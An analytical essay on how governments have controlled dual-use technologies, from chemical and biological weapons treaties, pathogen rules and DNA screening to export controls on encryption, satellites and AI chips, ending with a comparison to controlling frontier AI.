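In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons, considered that explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior scientist from Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had defected to Britain, and President Yeltsin had admitted that the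 programme existed.

The treaty's members spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. The first objection has some force, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. However, American and British experts who visited four Soviet Biopreparat sites in 1991 left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. Inspectors might well miss a small team, but they would have a fair chance of noticing a programme as big as the Soviet one.

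### A weapons treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check compliance:

1. Each member declares its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroys them while inspectors watch.
2. Each member declares industrial plants that handle more than set amounts of the chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains industrial chemicals such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.
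3. Inspectors visit a selection of the declared plants.
4. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The chemical industry helped design these rules. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so exporters had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

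Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline, and the OPCW then confirmed that no declared stocks remained anywhere.

The treaty has worked less well against undeclared weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But investigators found that the Syrian air force used sarin again in 2017, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that assigned blame for attacks, OPCW members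 voted to let the organisation's own staff assign it. In 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, the OPCW estimated that it might need to examine more than 100 further sites in Syria.

Less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The poison had arrived in a fake perfume bottle, and inspectors of chemical plants could not expect to find so small a quantity. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, and to use one in this case Britain would have needed to know where to look.

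### The select agent rules

Individuals can misuse pathogens too. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The United States already regulated transfers of some pathogens between laboratories. Congress now extended control to possession. Under the "select agent" rules, named after the list of dangerous organisms and toxins they cover, the main steps are:

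1. Federal health and agriculture officials decide which organisms and toxins belong on the list, and review it every two years.
2. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register, name an official who is responsible for compliance, and submit to inspection.
3. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Under the law that NIH's *USA Patriot Act* summarises, "restricted persons" may not possess, ship or receive a listed agent. They include people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism.
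4. The laboratory must get approval before sending an agent to another registered laboratory.
5. It must keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release.

Some agencies, such as the Defense Department, add stricter rules of their own, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much the 2002 law had harmed research. Their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared work on anthrax and Ebola before and after it, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, as a control. The table converts their figures, as reported in the review *Pathogen Security*, into a cost per paper.

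| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before | After | Cost per paper, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* says the laws raised the cost of research two- to fivefold and restricted international collaboration. But papers on the unregulated bacterium used for comparison also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase gives a rise in cost per paper of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

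Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for biodefence grew very fast after 2001, and the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose. Much of the new money would have paid for secure buildings and for scientists new to the field, who take time to produce papers. *Pathogen Security* also objects that the study ignored changes in the kind of research people were doing. The rules raised costs by an unknown amount.

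The benefit of these rules is even harder to measure, since nobody can count how many thefts they prevented. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory who was authorized to handle the bacteria. Background checks are weakest against a trusted employee. The rules didn't prevent serious mistakes either. In 2015 the Army discovered that a registered laboratory in Utah had been sending nearly 200 other laboratories live anthrax that its staff thought they had killed.

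### The dispute over more dangerous viruses

Until the 2000s, American controls mostly governed who could handle pathogens. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how attention then turned to research results. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic.

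A US government advisory board asked both teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board dropped its request after reading revised papers, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

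The scientists disagreed enormously about the risk of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory working on such a flu virus for a year had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance. Fouchier replied that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident records from high-security laboratories in general, while Fouchier multiplied together the effects of his own laboratory's precautions, including vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets. His method is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and a careless worker or a false assumption can defeat several at once.

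In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped about 20 projects, though the NIH later let roughly half of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a case-by-case review. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it for review, and agencies sent very few. Critics objected especially to the NIH's decision that coronavirus experiments it helped fund in Wuhan didn't qualify for review.

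The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and, in the meantime, to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's May and June 2025 instructions on suspending projects. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

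The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could also do serious damage to society. These outcomes include making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban would almost certainly cover the 2011 ferret experiments.

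Applicants must state in writing whether their work might produce such an outcome. If it might, a committee at their institution assesses the risks, and a single government review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the applications in which the applicant answered no. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, though institutions that take federal money must report it.

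Even people who wanted stricter rules have criticised the policy's wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, while the immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research generally. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a microbiologists' society wants the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

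The old suspension continues until agencies issue detailed guidance and the review body is working. United States Government gives 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

### Screening orders for DNA

Locking up samples of a virus is less useful if somebody can build the virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists showed that this was possible in 2002 by making poliovirus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order, so those companies are a chokepoint. Software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. The company also checks who the customer is, because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

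Companies began voluntarily screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the US government required federally funded life-science researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Trump's order of May 2025 required a new version, which the White House published on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

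NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main change, which is that a federal standards agency, NIST, will test the screening systems that suppliers used to vouch for themselves. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run a job unless an approved system has authorised it, apart from limited offline use. This last rule lets many laboratories own machines but restricts what the machines can make, whereas Bostrom suggested leaving synthesis to a few firms.

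The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027, and most are not yet in force. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises research institutions to prepare before the purchasing deadlines.

The policy's biggest gap is that it binds only people who take federal research money, so private laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other criticisms from biosecurity experts: the policy applies only in the United States, and it doesn't cover machines already in use or ways of altering a pathogen without synthetic DNA. NIST also has a lot to do quickly, with no guarantee of enough money.

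Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to all customers, but neither is law. Many companies want such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models might help somebody design a pathogen. A firm that screens competes with firms that save money by not screening, and a law that bound every firm would remove this disadvantage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture among the risks but expects foreign suppliers to adopt American standards to keep American customers.

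Supporters don't expect complete coverage soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and that 90 per cent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want it to be hard for a criminal to find out which suppliers would let an order through, since 80 per cent coverage does little to stop somebody who knows which suppliers don't screen.

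### Which designs people followed and which they evaded

Inspection worked best on large stockpiles that governments had declared. OPCW inspectors could confirm that Russia had destroyed the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it declared, but not that it had declared everything. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on an industrial scale.

Comparing the two treaties doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, though. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which had lost much of their military value. Inspectors probably didn't cause that decision, but they let each side see that the other was carrying it out. Soviet officials who believed the Americans were secretly making biological weapons had no such reassurance.

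People also complied more readily when compliance helped their business. Chemical exporters wanted their governments to join the treaty, and DNA manufacturers are asking for a law. The NIH guidelines showed in the 1970s that research funding is a strong incentive too, but it doesn't influence private companies or criminals who never apply for grants.

Rules that left people to judge their own work were easier to avoid, even in good faith. Under the 2017 review, an agency that thought a project was valuable also decided whether it was dangerous enough to need outside scrutiny. The 2026 policy still starts with researchers' own assessment of their work, but audits make it riskier for them to give a false one.

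Lists and general definitions both have drawbacks. A laboratory can easily tell whether it holds a select agent, but a new organism may not be on the list. A ban on dangerous outcomes covers new organisms, but scientists may not know whether it applies to their work, and that uncertainty may have hindered the tuberculosis projects. The chemical treaty uses both approaches. Its general definition made Novichok agents illegal as weapons before they appeared on any schedule. After the Salisbury poisonings, members added them to Schedule 1, which obliged countries to declare them.

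Finally, detecting a violation didn't guarantee a response. Investigators established that Syria had used chemical weapons while it was a member of the treaty, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. OPCW members took until April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Syria had still not given a complete account of its chemical weapons when rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

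## What export controls on encryption, satellites and chips achieved

Encryption programs are only sets of instructions, so they can be taken abroad without the physical sample that a smuggler of bacteria has to carry. In the early 1990s they fitted on a floppy disk or in a book, but the United States controlled their export as if they were weapons. It later did the same with commercial satellites, and since 2022 it has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train AI.

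### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the US Munitions List covered most encryption software, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption within the country, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption products abroad. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had a reason to oppose these sales because it intercepts foreign communications.

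In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officers opened a criminal investigation into Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because officials did not apply the rules to print. In 1994, for example, the State Department had let an engineer export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version of PGP and rebuilt the program from it.

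In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. At the start of each call, the phone would send a block of data that let police with both halves recover the key for that call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the only check on this block was a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make a strongly encrypted call that the police couldn't read. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and foreigners had no reason to want one when the US government held the keys.

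The rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because officials had told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, which the US constitution protects, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

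The relaxation came in stages:

- In 1992 officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.
- In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products.
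- In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world, after a single review.

### What a 40-bit key meant

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The table shows how long an attacker who tests a billion keys a second would need to try every key. On average, the attacker would find the right one after trying half of them.

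| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break one message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

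The rules also weakened the public keys with which a browser and a website set up a secure connection. Exported products could use only 512-bit public keys. (An attacker breaks these by factoring a large number, so their length isn't comparable with the lengths in the table.) Companies stopped needing the weak keys in 2000, but many left the code for them in place so that old software would still work. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack on that code called FREAK:

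1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection.
2. An attacker on the same network changes the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. The website, which still supports it, sends a 512-bit key.
4. A bug makes the browser accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key in a few hours on about $100 of rented computers. Because many websites reused the same key for a long time, the attacker can then read or alter other connections too.

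More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's own. Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depended on a prime number that 82 per cent of vulnerable web servers shared. After a week of computation for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Americans were therefore still exposed 15 years after the end of a rule meant to make foreigners' communications easier to read.

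### What the delay was worth

The agencies' gains are harder to describe because they are mostly secret. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption. A foreign government or a careful criminal could therefore get good encryption regardless of American law.

Most people, however, use whatever comes with their software, and most of that software was American. Some companies sold the weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two products. In 1996 Lotus offered foreign buyers of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but each message included 24 of those bits in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to search only the remaining 40 bits, which made its task about 17 million times easier than anyone else's. In 1997 Swedish newspapers reported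 that members of parliament were among the users.

A committee of the US National Research Council, most of whose members had seen classified evidence, recommended in 1996 that the government gradually relax the controls on encryption exports but not abolish them. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products, which suggests the agency had lost something valuable when strong encryption became normal. The controls probably gave it several years of easier access to the communications of people who weren't trying very hard to hide them, but they did much less against people who were.

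### Satellites

In the mid-1990s American companies used Chinese rockets to launch commercial satellites. After two launches failed, engineers from Hughes and Loral helped investigate, and members of Congress feared that their advice had also improved China's missiles. Congress returned communications satellites to the Munitions List with effect from March 1999, less than three years after Clinton had removed them. Even sales to close allies then needed arms licences.

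According to a widely quoted estimate, American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 83 per cent before the change in export controls to about 50 per cent in the years after. Other estimates use different years and show different declines. In 2012 the industry's trade association estimated the lost revenue at $21 billion over a decade.

The rules probably reduced American sales. The French manufacturer Alcatel advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007. But the telecommunications bust after 2000 also cut orders, European makers had become stronger, and some customers would have wanted a second supplier anyway. Nobody has convincingly separated these causes. In 2007 China also launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria.

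Congress let the president loosen satellite export rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

### Four years of chip rules

AI chips are much easier to control than software because they are physical objects and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. American rules apply to TSMC and ASML because both use American technology.

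On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad rule on chip exports, which restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had most of the computing power of its leading H100 but slower connections, and sold it legally in China for about seven months. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule in October 2023, removing the test of connection speed and so covering the H800. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a further tightening in December 2024, which closed more loopholes and restricted more chipmaking tools.

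In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for allies. The rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It exempted open-weight models because anyone can download them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. By then the Commerce Department had used a direct order to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

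Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules, then lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026 it went further and allowed for sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Under the new rule, exports of each product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, an American laboratory must test samples, and buyers must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

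Amodei compared such sales to arming North Korea. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation in December 2025.

Beijing has done more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The two companies had to keep most of their allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October, then stopped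 shipping them without explaining why.

### The rules in late 2026

For years Chinese companies could legally rent foreign data centres' chips, even when they could not legally import the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this from 19 November. A data centre now needs a licence to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier, a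 cluster that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

| Export | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Newest AI chips to China | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| H200 and weaker chips to China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| Large-scale remote access for Chinese companies | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
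| AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States |

The rule on subsidiaries dates from 2023, but the withdrawal of the diffusion rule left companies unsure whether it still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that officials confirmed in May that the subsidiary rule still applied.

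Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, although the same chips could train a language model. Enforcement will therefore depend on data centres knowing what their customers are doing and reporting it truthfully.

### How many chips got through

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. CNAS (2025) estimated that they brought in about 140,000 in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

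Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells.

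The estimate depends most on the adjustment for undetected smuggling. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. If investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the total would be 1.2 million. The first method gives a lower median of 530,000, because some allegations may be wrong and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. The detection rate is an educated guess, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

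Trade records offer an independent way to check for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though two countries' customs records often differ for legitimate reasons.

A few large operations may account for much of the trade. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and that Trump suggested his commerce secretary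 may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

Smuggled chips can cost 50 to 100 per cent more than the normal price, so the embargo works like a tax on those who buy them. These buyers also have to do without the manufacturer's support.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

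The best evidence that export controls on chips had an effect concerns hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. It adjusted for quality by multiplying the number of each model by that model's theoretical speed. On this measure, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

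The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, had reached a similar figure by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, which still left it far behind.

The controls on equipment and parts seem to matter more than those on finished chips. Without ASML's best machines, China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a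 more optimistic estimate for processors, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines, but these processors would still need memory.

Opponents of the controls point to how quickly Chinese companies have adapted. Before the restrictions Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and was on course to become the market leader. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but Beijing's own import limits now help it too. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

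People who argue that better software can make up for restricted chips often cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and wrote its software to compensate for their slow connections. But the H800 was a powerful chip that the first version of the rules allowed, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of a badly drawn limit than of what a company can do without good chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that when DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's chips, technical problems delayed the model and the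 company went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

By Epoch AI's count, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Smuggled and rented chips may partly explain why the gap is so small, and Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. The shortage of computing power may hurt them more when they run many experiments at once or serve millions of customers, which tests of a single model don't measure.

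Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. The H200s in Hong Kong give some idea of what unrestricted trade might add. Their computing power equals about half of all that China had legally imported or made for itself by the end of 2025.

### Availability, copying and cost

The satellite case suggests that export controls depend more on whether foreign suppliers exist than on how hard the technology is to copy. Hardly anyone can copy a satellite, but European companies already made good ones, so the controls moved sales from American firms to European ones. Encryption was easy to copy and available from foreign suppliers, so the controls could only affect people who accepted whatever encryption their software offered. AI chips are hard to copy, and no foreign supplier can yet replace Nvidia on a large scale, so the chip controls have had the clearest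 effect on what a rival can build, despite smuggling.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. The American advantage in chips also depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies lose sales under the controls too. Some US senators want to compel the Dutch and the Japanese to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese company can also train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and send the weights home over the internet, as easily as people once sent the encryption program PGP abroad.

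The cost to American companies affected how long the restrictions lasted. Software makers, satellite makers and Nvidia could tell Washington roughly how much money they were losing, whereas the benefits of the restrictions were secret or hypothetical. Nvidia said in 2025 that the restrictions would cut its sales by $8 billion in one quarter. But lost sales don't necessarily mean less innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty companies, which found that the chip controls had not harmed innovation.

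Relaxing an export control doesn't always recover the lost sales. By the time the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, the Chinese government had decided it preferred to build its own chip industry.

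## Whether AI can be controlled as these technologies were

Training frontier AI requires scarce machines, as enriching uranium does. But the finished model is a file, which people can copy as easily as an encryption program. How well the earlier controls would work for AI therefore depends on whether a government applies them to the machines or to the model.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Encryption | Frontier AI |
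|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few; made-to-order DNA is a partial chokepoint | None | Advanced chips for training; far fewer to run a copy |
| Civil and military use | Same plants, but bombs need more enrichment or extracted plutonium | Same equipment, often the same microbes | Same software | Often the same model |
| Visibility to inspectors | Large plants, radioactive traces | Small laboratories, easy to hide | Almost none | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
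| Ease of copying | Very hard | Microbes multiply, but using them takes skill | Trivial | Trivial with the weights, very hard without |
| Developers | Governments; nine have the bomb | Mostly governments so far, but many laboratories have the means | Companies, academics, hobbyists | A few private companies, with many others months behind |
| Economic value | Under 10% of world energy | Very large, through medicine and farming | Essential to online commerce | Potentially very large in most industries |
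| Agreement about the danger | Broad since 1945 | Broad on weapons, weak on research | Weak | Weak |

In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) claims that AI compares unfavourably with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on every condition that helped governments control those weapons, such as high barriers to entry. That claim is too sweeping, because the barriers are low for somebody downloading an open model but very high for somebody training a frontier one. A large AI data centre is also much easier to find than a biological laboratory.

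### When dual-use technologies allow arms control

Two governments that agree to limit a weapon need to catch each other cheating without giving away their other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two features of a technology decide how hard this is. One is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors need closer access. The other is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If it is everywhere, an inspector who looks at one example may learn about much else. The combinations give four kinds of technology:

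| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, mostly with limited inspections or none: warships |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

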